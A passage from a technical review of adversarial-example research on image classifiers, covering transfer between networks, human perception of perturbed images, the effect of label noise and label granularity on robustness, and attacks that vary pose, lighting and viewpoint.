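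Their experiment on transfer avoids this difficulty because it used networks trained on ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, even when the architecture was the same. If fragile features were simply there in the data for any network to learn, we would expect networks to share more of them. The result suggests that which fragile features a network learns depends on what its training rewards, and training on class names rewards anything that predicts the class name. Training without labels did not solve the problem, though. When Li and colleagues trained on the robust pictures with all four methods, the worst of the resulting classifiers had a robust accuracy of 0.23%.

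### Whether people can guess what the network sees

All of this assumes that people ignore the patterns an attack exploits. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested that assumption, mostly with "fooling images", which are abstract patterns that another program evolved until a network labelled them with high confidence as bagels, pinwheels or keyboards. These images isolate what a network responds to, but they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they have no correct label to preserve. Participants had to guess which label a machine had given each image, and were not limited to the brief exposures used in other experiments.

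Zhou and Firestone asked 200 participants to choose between the network's label for an image and one random alternative. Participants chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When all 48 labels were on offer, 88% of participants still did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone also showed participants handwritten digits that an attack had altered and asked which other digit the machine had classified each one as, and 89% did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine judgements of such images are closely related.

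In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and objected to the measure. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing yields one match on average, so someone who matched the network on two images and disagreed on 46 counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they were blindfolded. Average agreement was more modest, at 10% with 48 labels, where chance is 2%, and 16% for the altered digits, where chance is 11%. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half the images.

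Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, 200 people labelled ten of the fooling images, choosing from four labels each time, so chance agreement with the network was 25%. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels named things that shared an obvious feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the wrong labels for an orange curve that the network called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The standardised effect size (Cohen's $d$, the difference from chance divided by the spread between participants) dropped from 1.54 to 0.30. For noise-like images that the team generated to fool two ImageNet networks, agreement was at chance for every image. Choosing images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed did not help either. Participants seem to have guessed sensibly from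 colour and shape, which narrow down the possibilities for a person but do not identify one object among a thousand.

### Small perturbations and human choices

Perturbed photographs bear more directly on the original question. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed their attack to be as likely as possible to affect people. They attacked ten networks at once, since perturbations that fool many networks transfer better, and blurred each network's input the way the eye blurs the outer part of its view. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, which is visible but leaves the object recognisable. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider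 or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

A perturbation could lower accuracy merely by degrading the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues included two controls. In one, they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but changed a test network's answer on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most participants made more errors with the original perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. In the other control, the picture matched neither choice, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People chose the target class more often than chance in all three groups, but the bias was significant only in their quicker responses.

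The effect was small. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the perturbations lowered human accuracy by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, in which the real perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the inverted one (95% confidence interval, $d = 0.66$). The number of participants in every group matches that in Elsayed and colleagues, so this is probably the same data and not a replication. When people had unlimited time, their error rate for cats and dogs was still 13.5% with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the control, which suggests that part of the effect came from the perturbation hiding useful detail.

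In their other experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues replaced the short exposures with unlimited viewing time and used smaller perturbations, which changed pixels by 2 to 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same original object, so that object could not explain their choice.

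| What the two versions were | Participants | Bias towards the network's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed to look more, or less, like the object actually shown | 389 | 3 to 5 points above chance |
| Perturbed towards another class, or with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points above chance |
| Perturbed towards one of two other classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points above chance |

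The bias appeared for every class tested and grew with the size of the perturbation. The comparison between two other classes is the most informative. Both versions of the picture had been attacked, so damage to the picture cannot easily explain why people favoured the one whose target they were asked about. People therefore respond to what these attacks add, but they give it very little weight. A bias of six points means choosing the network's answer 56 times in 100 when nothing else distinguishes the pictures, while the same kind of perturbation can override everything else in a network's input.

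This could mean that people use the same non-robust features as networks, only much more weakly. Networks would then fail at the label level because they give these features too much weight, and they could correct this without learning new features. But an attack also moves robust features slightly, as Goh pointed out in objecting to the random relabelling, and people may be responding to that. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations broke up the edges of objects, strengthened other edges and changed textures, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that networks which rely more on shape predict human choices better. Both findings fit the idea that people respond to faint changes in features they already use.

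## Whether cleaner and finer labels make networks more robust

If networks are vulnerable because of the labels they are trained on, changing the labels while keeping the images should change how robust the networks are. Labels can be wrong, as when a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", or correct but coarse. A network trained to label cats, frogs and horses all as "animal" doesn't need to learn how they differ. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that both faults make networks vulnerable. Benign overfitting is when a network memorises wrong labels but still does well on new images.

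### Memorised wrong labels

Nakkiran's black and white images had already provided a case in which memorising wrong labels made a network fragile. Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it must. Suppose the images fall into $N$ clumps, each small enough to fit inside a ball of radius $\rho$ and each containing only one class. Every clump has a probability of at least $c/N$. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and a classifier fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones. If the number of training images $m$ satisfies

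$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta c}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every clump contains a mislabelled training image. This follows because the chance that a given clump has none is at most $(1-\eta c/N)^m \le e^{-\eta c m/N} \le \delta/N$, and there are $N$ clumps. Any new image in a clump is then within $2\rho$ of a point that the classifier gets wrong, so a perturbation of size $2\rho$ is enough to cause an error.

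With 100 equally common clumps and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 training images make this 95% certain. The classifier may still be right about practically every new image, for example if it is wrong only on the mislabelled training images.

The theorem holds for any kind of model, but it only matters if $2\rho$ is small. Two photographs of different cats usually differ by far more than an attack is allowed to change a photograph, so the theorem does not explain why tiny perturbations work on photographs. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them.

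They tested the idea on 4,000 training images, each made by adding random pixel noise to the same handwritten 0 or the same handwritten 1, and flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the copies were too similar for the network to memorise the flipped labels, and it stayed robust. When the noise had a variance of 1, the network fitted every label. For some flip rates, its ordinary error then stayed near zero while its error under attack rose sharply. The adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training images in the network's internal features, and there were far fewer early in training, before the network had fitted the flipped labels. On the full MNIST dataset, random labels also raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary error.

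### Wrong labels in real datasets

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found several that networks learned under ordinary training but not under adversarial training. They suggest that adversarial training works partly by keeping networks from learning such labels.

Their controlled test supports this only in part. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, and an ordinary network fitted them all. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000, and about 8,100 of these would have received a wrong label, since a random choice among ten digits is right a tenth of the time. The adversarially trained network must therefore have fitted about 7,100 wrong labels and failed to fit only about one in eight.

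Adversarial training also fails to fit some images that are correctly labelled but unusual. On CIFAR-10, training against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 1 lowered accuracy on the training images from 99.98% to 86.03%, and on test images from 95.25% to 81.62%. Sanyal and colleagues explain that a rare kind of cat and a mislabelled dog pose the same problem in training, because few similar images have the same label. Ordinary training memorises both, and in their two-dimensional examples it puts the boundary very close to many small groups of points. Correcting the wrong labels would leave the rare images and the narrow margins around them in place.

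These experiments add wrong labels and measure the harm. They do not show how much robustness a network would gain if a real dataset were cleaned, and Sanyal and colleagues say that cleaning alone is not enough. It is also unclear whether an error near a memorised label is a label-level failure, since it may come only from a misplaced boundary, which better labels would also correct.

### Coarse labels and simple boundaries

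Coarse labels could cause a different problem by letting a network succeed with too simple a boundary. Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of points on a grid. One class has its clusters at $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and so on, and the other at $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and so on. A straight line between the two diagonal rows separates the classes perfectly, but it can be no more than 0.35 from the cluster centres on both sides. A rule that gives each point the class of its nearest grid point keeps the boundary 0.5 away from every centre. Both rules fit the class labels, so training on those labels gives no reason to favour the second. If every cluster had its own label, the network would also have to separate neighbours within a row, and a single line would not be enough.

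Their theorem for this setting guarantees only that a straight line has an error of at least 0.0005 under attack, so it proves that the problem exists but not that it is large. In a simulation, a network trained with one label per cluster had wider margins than one trained on the two classes, but adversarial training on the two classes gave even wider margins.

For a test on photographs, they used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They trained one ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the 20 group labels and another on the 100 class labels. To get a group prediction from the second network, they summed its logits (the class scores it computes before converting them to probabilities) within each group. They then attacked both networks with projected gradient descent and counted only errors that changed the group. The network trained on class labels made fewer errors at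 every perturbation size they tested.

### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) offer a mechanism that would explain such a result. They consider $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that are perpendicular to each other and have length $\sqrt d$. Each input is a randomly chosen centre plus normally distributed noise. About half the clusters, the set $J_+$, have the label $+1$, and the rest, $J_-$, have the label $-1$. A robust network would have a separate detector for each cluster and would withstand perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt d$.

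They prove that gradient descent on the two labels finds something else. Their network has one hidden layer of units that output zero when their input is negative. Starting from small random weights, every unit on the positive side comes to point along the average of all the positive centres, and every unit on the negative side along the average of the negative ones. Up to a constant factor, the network computes

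$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\langle \mu_j, x\rangle\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\langle \mu_j, x\rangle\Big),$$

where $\langle \mu_j, x\rangle$ measures how much of centre $j$ the input contains and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. Almost every clean input gets the right answer. An attacker can subtract a little of every positive centre and add a little of every negative one, and because the network sums them all, these changes accumulate. A perturbation proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to reverse nearly every answer. This resembles the toy problem with 100 noisy numbers, except that here each cluster centre is a perfectly robust feature by itself. The fragile feature is the sum that the network makes of them.

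When each training input is instead labelled with its own cluster, gradient descent learns the separate detectors. Summing the resulting probabilities separately over the positive and negative clusters gives a two-class network that withstands perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant. Finer labels do not guarantee this robustness, which depends on the solution gradient descent finds. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the averaging network, because each of its detectors also includes the sum of all the centres on its side.

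The proof requires many more dimensions than clusters, with $d$ at least of order $k^{10}$, and it fixes the network's second layer. Simulations with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions also produced averaging, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 inputs did not prevent it. But averaging depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights, so it may not occur in networks trained in other ways.

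Li, Pan and colleagues looked for averaging in CIFAR-10 by replacing the last layer of a trained network with the two-layer network from their theory. When they trained these last layers on two labels, each unit responded about equally to all five classes under one label. With ten labels, each unit responded mainly to one class. They found a similar pattern using image features from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. In both cases the features for the separate classes already existed and only the layers on top averaged them, so these results do not show that a full network trained on two labels fails to learn separate features.

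### Ten classes turned into two

Li, Pan and colleagues therefore tested robustness directly by training whole networks from scratch. They trained one ResNet18 on two labels and another on the original ten. On MNIST the two labels were odd and even digits. On CIFAR-10 they were the first five classes in the dataset's list (aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer) and the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). To turn the ten-label network into a two-class one, they added the logits for the first five classes and subtracted those for the other five. They measured robust accuracy under projected gradient descent for a range of perturbation sizes. As the perturbations grew, the network trained on ten labels kept a higher robust accuracy than the one trained on two, on both datasets and under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits.

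This agrees with the CIFAR-100 result but is a poor test of feature averaging, because the experiment adds up logits rather than probabilities, as the theorem does. The difference matters in the idealised problem. For 10 clusters, five for each label, and an input exactly at the centre of one cluster, the table gives the smallest perturbation that reverses the answer, calculated without noise.

| How the network reaches its answer | Smallest perturbation | Size when $d = 3{,}072$ |
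|---|---|---|
| Averages the clusters on each side | $\sqrt{d/10}$ | 17.5 |
| Detects each cluster separately, then adds up the logits | $\sqrt{d/6}$ | 22.6 |
| Detects each cluster separately, then follows the strongest detector | $\sqrt{d/2}$ | 39.2 |

When the logits are large, adding probabilities gives nearly the same result as following the strongest detector. Adding logits lets an attacker raise all five opposing detectors slightly, and the small increases accumulate much as they do in the averaging network. As the number of clusters grows, the sizes in the first two rows keep shrinking, while the size in the third row stays the same. If real networks behaved like the idealised ones, this experiment would capture only a small part of the gain that finer labels make possible. Otherwise, the observed gain may have another cause.

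Better ordinary accuracy might explain the gains in robust accuracy, since it can raise robust accuracy without making a network any harder to fool. Comparing attack rates would show whether this happened. This explanation is less likely for CIFAR-100, where Sanyal and colleagues used 20 coarse classes. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that finer labels made a negligible difference to ordinary accuracy on that dataset once there were more than 15 coarse classes. Both robustness comparisons used projected gradient descent, and a stronger attack might narrow the gaps.

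### How the classes are grouped

Finer labels do not always improve ordinary accuracy. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) took eight classes from each of four image datasets and split them into two groups of four. It compared small networks trained on the eight class labels with others trained on the two group labels, adding up the class probabilities within each group to turn eight-label predictions into two-label ones. Training on eight labels helped when there were few training images relative to the network's size. With more images or a smaller network, training on two labels was better, apparently because the network had difficulty learning distinctions it did not need.

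Pirovano and colleagues found that the effect of finer labels also depended on how the original classes were grouped. Finer labels consistently helped when the task needed most of the boundaries between those classes, and never helped when it needed few of them. For example, a network can separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks by looking for paws or wheels, without telling a cat from a dog. If the task is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, it must also tell cats from dogs.

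Li, Pan and colleagues grouped classes in a way that favours finer labels. They grouped digits into odd and even, though the digits in each group don't look alike, and their CIFAR-10 groups put cats with aeroplanes and dogs with ships. Their ResNet18 also had millions of parameters for 50,000 training images. Sanyal and colleagues used the natural groups in CIFAR-100, so their result is better evidence that finer labels help in ordinary use. It is uncertain whether the gain persists in larger models. In a paper revised in July 2026, Pirovano and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy and left transformers, the architecture behind many large models, to future work.

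### Classes that lie close together

Finer labels also create classes that are harder to tell apart. In *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019) selected subsets of 50 species from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One subset contained species that look alike to a trained network, and another contained species that look different. They trained the final stage of the same network on each subset and attacked each resulting classifier with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

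| Species in the subset | Average perturbation needed, relative to the image | Accuracy after a five-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.0095 | 1.07% |
| Random | 0.0159 | 3.74% |
| Different | 0.0216 | 6.94% |

For similar species, the perturbation needed was less than half as large. This fits a survey of 77 papers, *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), which found that, in general, robustness improves with the distance between classes. The survey also lists finer labels among the things that can improve robustness.

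The two findings are compatible because they are based on different definitions of an error. Cui and colleagues compared different birds and counted every change of species as an error. The CIFAR-100 comparison used the same images for both networks and did not count attacks that turned one class into another in the same group. Splitting "sparrow" into ten species would give an attacker more nearby boundaries to cross, but could still make it harder to turn a sparrow into a gull. Finer labels should therefore help most when a network is trained on them but only has to give the broader group as its answer.

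Coarse labels can also improve robustness. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) adversarially trains one network on coarse labels alone and others on the fine classes within each group, and reports better robustness to attacks that change the coarse class. In *Nested Learning For Multi-Granular Tasks* (2020), adding coarsely labelled images to a fixed set of finely labelled ones made fine-label predictions more robust. The extra images may explain some of that gain, but the network was also more robust than networks trained with a larger number of fine labels.

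### Label detail in pre-training

Label detail has a small effect on a different kind of robustness, the ability to handle images from unfamiliar cameras. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pre-trained networks on ImageNet after merging its 1,000 classes into as few as five. They then trained the networks further to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested them on cameras that had supplied no training images. They compared each network's score on these new cameras with the score predicted from its performance on the familiar ones.

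Networks were most robust when pre-trained with all 1,000 classes. Merging the classes into 232 lowered robustness slightly, merging them further into 37 made no more difference, and merging them into 17 caused another noticeable drop. Even with five classes, pre-trained networks were clearly more robust than networks without pre-training. The number of images mattered more. Pre-training on 25,000 images helped considerably, but 5,000 gave almost no benefit. With the total number of images fixed, having four times as many classes made no difference.

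These results are not direct evidence about adversarial examples, because no one attacked the networks. A new camera brings new backgrounds, angles and lighting, so this is mainly a test of viewing conditions. Label detail had only a small effect, roughly as expected if richer labels do little to prevent failures caused by a change in those conditions.

### How much the labels explain

The CIFAR-100 comparison is the best evidence that label detail affects vulnerability to attack, because it changed the labels but kept the same images. But finer labels don't remove most of the vulnerability. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues tested had learned all ten classes, and small perturbations still made it misclassify almost every image. Some of those errors would disappear if confusing a cat with a deer did not count as a mistake. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds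 of dog, and small perturbations still fooled AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

A defender of feature averaging could reply that even "beagle" is a coarse label, covering beagles seen from the front, from the side and asleep, and that the network averages over these. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which clusters should matter. Labelling the parts of an object is one way to specify them. Li, Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues in 2022 and by Xiao Li and colleagues in 2024, in which networks that recognised an object from its parts resisted attacks better, without extra images or larger models. A part label carries more information than a finer class name, because it also marks where the part is in the picture.

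## Misclassification caused by unusual viewpoints and lighting

Finer labels leave most of the vulnerability in place. If adversarial examples instead come from failing to generalise across viewing conditions, the remedy is to train on photographs taken from more angles and in more kinds of light. Networks do fail when viewing conditions change. For example, an ImageNet classifier that recognises a school bus from the front can misclassify the same bus once it has flipped over. It is less clear whether such failures are related to those caused by tiny pixel perturbations.

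### Searching over poses instead of pixels

A rendering program does the job of $g$ in the equation $x = g(y, o, v, n)$, turning a description of a scene into an image. An attacker with such a program can keep the object fixed and search over the viewing parameters. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, described the pose of an object by six numbers $w$, three for its rotation and three for its position, and looked for

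$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} f_t\big(R(w)\big),$$

where $R(w)$ is the rendered image and $f_t$ is the probability that the network assigns to a chosen wrong label $t$. Their main renderer does not provide gradients, so they estimated the slope of the loss $L$ for each pose parameter from two slightly different renders:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001.$$

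The method would be very slow for the 150,528 values of a photograph, but it is fast for a handful of pose parameters. When the target was one of an object's 50 most common wrong labels, the method typically produced that label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search over poses.

Alcorn and colleagues used 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, mostly vehicles and things found near roads. They first rendered each object from 36 common views. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled 83% of these renders correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so it could recognise the objects. They then rendered each object in a million random poses under each of three lighting settings. The classifier labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of these renders, hence the paper's claim that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. Accuracy ranged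 from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella, and was similarly low overall in all three lighting settings.

The 97% error rate depends heavily on which poses are counted. The random poses were spread evenly over 28 units of depth, while the common views were 4 to 8 units from the camera, and the correct answers clustered close to the camera. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested the same kind of network on ten other objects, turned in any direction but always close up, and it was right 68.8% of the time on average. Some of those objects, such as a baseball and an orange, look much the same from every side, which would make them easier, but the gap from 3% is still very large.

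Alcorn and colleagues also report that rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees is typically enough to cause an error. They started from poses that the network had classified correctly during the random search. Such poses are rare and scattered, so many were probably already close to a pose that the network misclassifies. The common views included a full circle of turns in steps of 30 degrees, and the network classified most of them correctly, so the figure does not mean that a ten-degree turn makes a bus seen from the front unrecognisable.

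### Whether the errors carry over to other networks

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and showed them to other networks. AlexNet was wrong on 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, failed on 75.5%.

The figure for AlexNet is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so almost any pose would have "transferred". The wrong labels are more informative. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 for 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so for 10.1%, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labels. The networks therefore share something that leads them to the same mistakes.

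Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks, which supported the idea that networks share non-robust features. Here, transfer could also result from gaps in the training data. All three classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and if those photographs include no overturned buses, none of the classifiers has been trained to recognise one. Transfer alone therefore cannot show whether the classifiers failed to generalise across labels or across viewing conditions.

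### Rare poses as ordinary distribution shift

People usually photograph vehicles upright and from the side or front. To check whether the misclassified poses were missing from ImageNet, Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of each object's class for those closest to each render, and found none that looked similar. However, they measured closeness with AlexNet's internal features. A network that cannot recognise an upside-down bus might also fail to match it to a photograph of one, so the test supports the idea that these poses are rare but does not prove it.

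Balls are a better check because turning a ball hardly changes how it looks. Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random search with three soccer balls and found error rates of 4% to 5%. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of nearly 50%, but the wrong labels were often reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. The low error rates for soccer balls also suggest that distance from the camera alone does not explain the failures on vehicles, although photographs may show distant soccer balls more often than distant jeeps.

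Inception-v3 also makes these errors on real photographs, so the renderer is not their only cause. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that the network had misclassified and posed their 3D models to match. When a photograph showed an unusual view, the network also misclassified the matching render 98.3% of the time.

These errors look like ordinary distribution shift, in which a model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in its training distribution. They are easier to find than the errors caused by pixel attacks, because random pixel noise does little harm, whereas random poses cause errors almost everywhere in the space that Alcorn and colleagues sampled. The network was also less confident when it misclassified a pose, typically giving its answer a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.41 when it was right.

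### Small changes to lighting, material and shape

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017), Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested whether small changes to a scene, and not only large changes of pose, can fool a network as small changes to pixels do. They fine-tuned AlexNet and ResNet-34 on renders of objects from 55 categories, then attacked 233 correctly classified renders. One attack changed pixels directly. The others changed the direction each visible point of the surface faces, the light arriving from each direction, or how the material reflects light. No attack could change any pixel of the final image by more than 18 brightness steps.

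| What the attack changed | Success on AlexNet | Success on ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Surface directions | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Surface directions, lighting and material together | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The attack on surface directions succeeded almost as often as the pixel attack, and it worked in nearly the same way. It set a separate value for each point of the surface, so it could adjust the image almost pixel by pixel. It also changed the object's shape, which is not a viewing condition. Attacks on lighting, which is a viewing condition, usually failed, even though they changed the image several times as much as the pixel attack did.

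Zeng and colleagues used a more realistic renderer and searched over 14 parameters covering the lighting and the object's rotation, position and colour. Their search fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6, while pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 99 and 102. The search's success rates were low partly because it used the images that the networks classified most confidently. Zeng and colleagues also say that a better search might find more errors. Madan and colleagues achieved a 71% attack rate by moving the camera within its training range, which suggests that Zeng and colleagues were right.

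Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a pixel perturbation might be equivalent to a small change in the scene. They searched for surface directions, lighting and material that would reproduce images altered by a pixel attack, but made almost no progress. AlexNet gave the attacker's label to only 8 of the closest renders and the correct label to the vast majority. The search might have missed a solution, but the result is strong evidence that typical pixel perturbations do not correspond to any change of lighting. Zeng and colleagues point out that they could correspond to repainting the object point by point.

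### Attacks that a child could carry out

In *Catastrophic Child's Play*, Ho, Leung and colleagues tested two changes that need no computer, turning a real object and shaking the camera. A drone photographed 460 objects in 23 ImageNet classes from eight directions, taking 30 nearly identical pictures from each as it hovered. To check that the objects stayed recognisable, they showed people one picture for 750 milliseconds, had them count coloured dots, and then showed them a second picture. People judged that both pictures showed the same object for 91.6% of the pairs that differed by camera shake and 81.5% of those that differed in pose. The test used only the pairs that people judged to show the same object.

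Ho and colleagues averaged the results of AlexNet, ResNet34 and VGG16. The table's last column gives the average for three versions of training against pixel attacks.

| Training photographs | Recognised after camera shake | Recognised after change of pose | After change of pose, with training against pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.7% | 47.2% | 47.5% |
| Drone photographs, front only | 82.0% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
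| Drone photographs, all eight directions | 87.1% | 79.1% | 72.3% |

Training on photographs taken from all directions helped more than any other defence. There were eight times as many of these photographs as frontal ones, which could explain some of the gain. But the training improved recognition by 15 points when the pose changed and by only 5 when the camera shook, so the variety of views probably mattered too. Training against pixel attacks made no difference to networks trained on ImageNet and harmed the others. Weakness to pixel changes and weakness to pose changes therefore seem to be at least partly separate problems.

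The errors after camera shake are harder to attribute to one kind of failure. When Ho and colleagues picked the most damaging of five pictures for each test, recognition by the ImageNet networks fell from 73.7% to 51.3%. The networks must therefore have changed their answers between frames that show the same front view, which an unusual pose cannot explain. Motion blur might explain it. Alternatively, the networks may have placed the boundary between two labels slightly wrong, in which case the errors come from neither kind of failure.

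### Training against adversarial viewpoints

If rare poses cause the errors, training on those poses should remove them. Alcorn and colleagues tried this by training AlexNet on ImageNet together with misclassified renders of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular 3D models, perhaps with help from their plain grey background, but not how a vehicle looks from an unusual angle.

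Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, had more success with a larger and more varied set of objects. They made 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes and kept a tenth of them for testing. For each object they trained a neural radiance field, a model that learns from pictures of an object to render it from new viewpoints. They then adapted the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to viewpoints:

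$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{p(v_i)} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{v_i \sim p(v_i)}\big[L(f_\theta(R(v_i)), y_i)\big] + \lambda H\big(p(v_i)\big) \Big).$$

The inner step searches for a distribution $p(v_i)$ of bad viewpoints for object $i$. The entropy $H$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out, so this term keeps the search from settling on one bad viewpoint. The outer step trains the network on renders drawn from these distributions, along with ordinary ImageNet photographs. To save time, Ruan and colleagues updated the viewpoints of only some objects in each round. The viewpoints became less varied late in training, which led the network to overfit to them, so Ruan and colleagues let objects of the same class share viewpoints.

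The table gives accuracy on viewpoints that the same kind of search found for the test objects. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet-50.

| Renders added to training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Common viewpoints | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random viewpoints | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial viewpoints | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Training on renders from random viewpoints helped more than training on renders from common ones, although both sets showed the same objects. Familiarity with rendered images cannot explain the difference, so the variety of views must matter. This is expected if the errors come from failing to generalise across viewing conditions. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed.

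The gains were much smaller on real photographs. In frames from videos of everyday objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.7% for shoes and from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. These images also differ from ImageNet's in ways this training did not address, such as their backgrounds.

### Larger models and vision-language models

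Ruan and colleagues also assembled a test set of about 100,000 renders from adversarial viewpoints, which they found by attacking ViT-B/16. The best of 40 existing ImageNet models labelled 29.4% of the renders correctly. Models adversarially trained against pixel changes did poorly, which agrees with the drone experiment.

They then tested vision-language models, which are trained on pictures paired with text and can classify images without further training on the labels. The table compares the models' accuracy on ordinary and adversarial views of the synthetic objects.

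| Model | Ordinary views | Adversarial views |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP, largest version tested | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP | 70.7% | 40.1% |
| BLIP-2, largest version tested | 83.8% | 57.9% |

Larger models did better on both ordinary and adversarial views. Every model that Ruan and colleagues tested, except the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, scored 26 to 31 percentage points lower on adversarial views than on ordinary ones. Searching for viewpoints that fool BLIP-2 itself would probably have lowered its score further, since these viewpoints were chosen to fool a different network.

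These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are not estimates for 2026 vision-language models. The early error rates were no longer typical even by 2023. In another test by Ruan and colleagues, random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 64% of the time but Swin-B, a transformer, only 20% of the time. Alcorn and colleagues' 97% came from a wider range of views than this test used, which is another reason not to apply it to later models. A deliberate search still fooled Swin-B 74% of the time, so better models had reduced errors much less at the worst viewpoints than at random ones.

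### Whether a new view cures the error

If an unusual viewing condition caused an error, restoring a normal one should correct it. The network does recognise the overturned bus again once it is upright. Pixel perturbations at first seemed to behave the same way. Athalye and colleagues cite studies from 2016 and 2017 in which standard adversarial examples often stopped working after small changes of view. One of these, by Lu and colleagues, had a title saying there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for self-driving cars.

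Moving the camera can correct the misclassification of an adversarial image because the attacker fitted the perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels, which the move disturbs. This does not show that the original view caused the error, since the network classified the unaltered image correctly from the same view. A fairer test is to look for a single perturbation that fools the network from many views.

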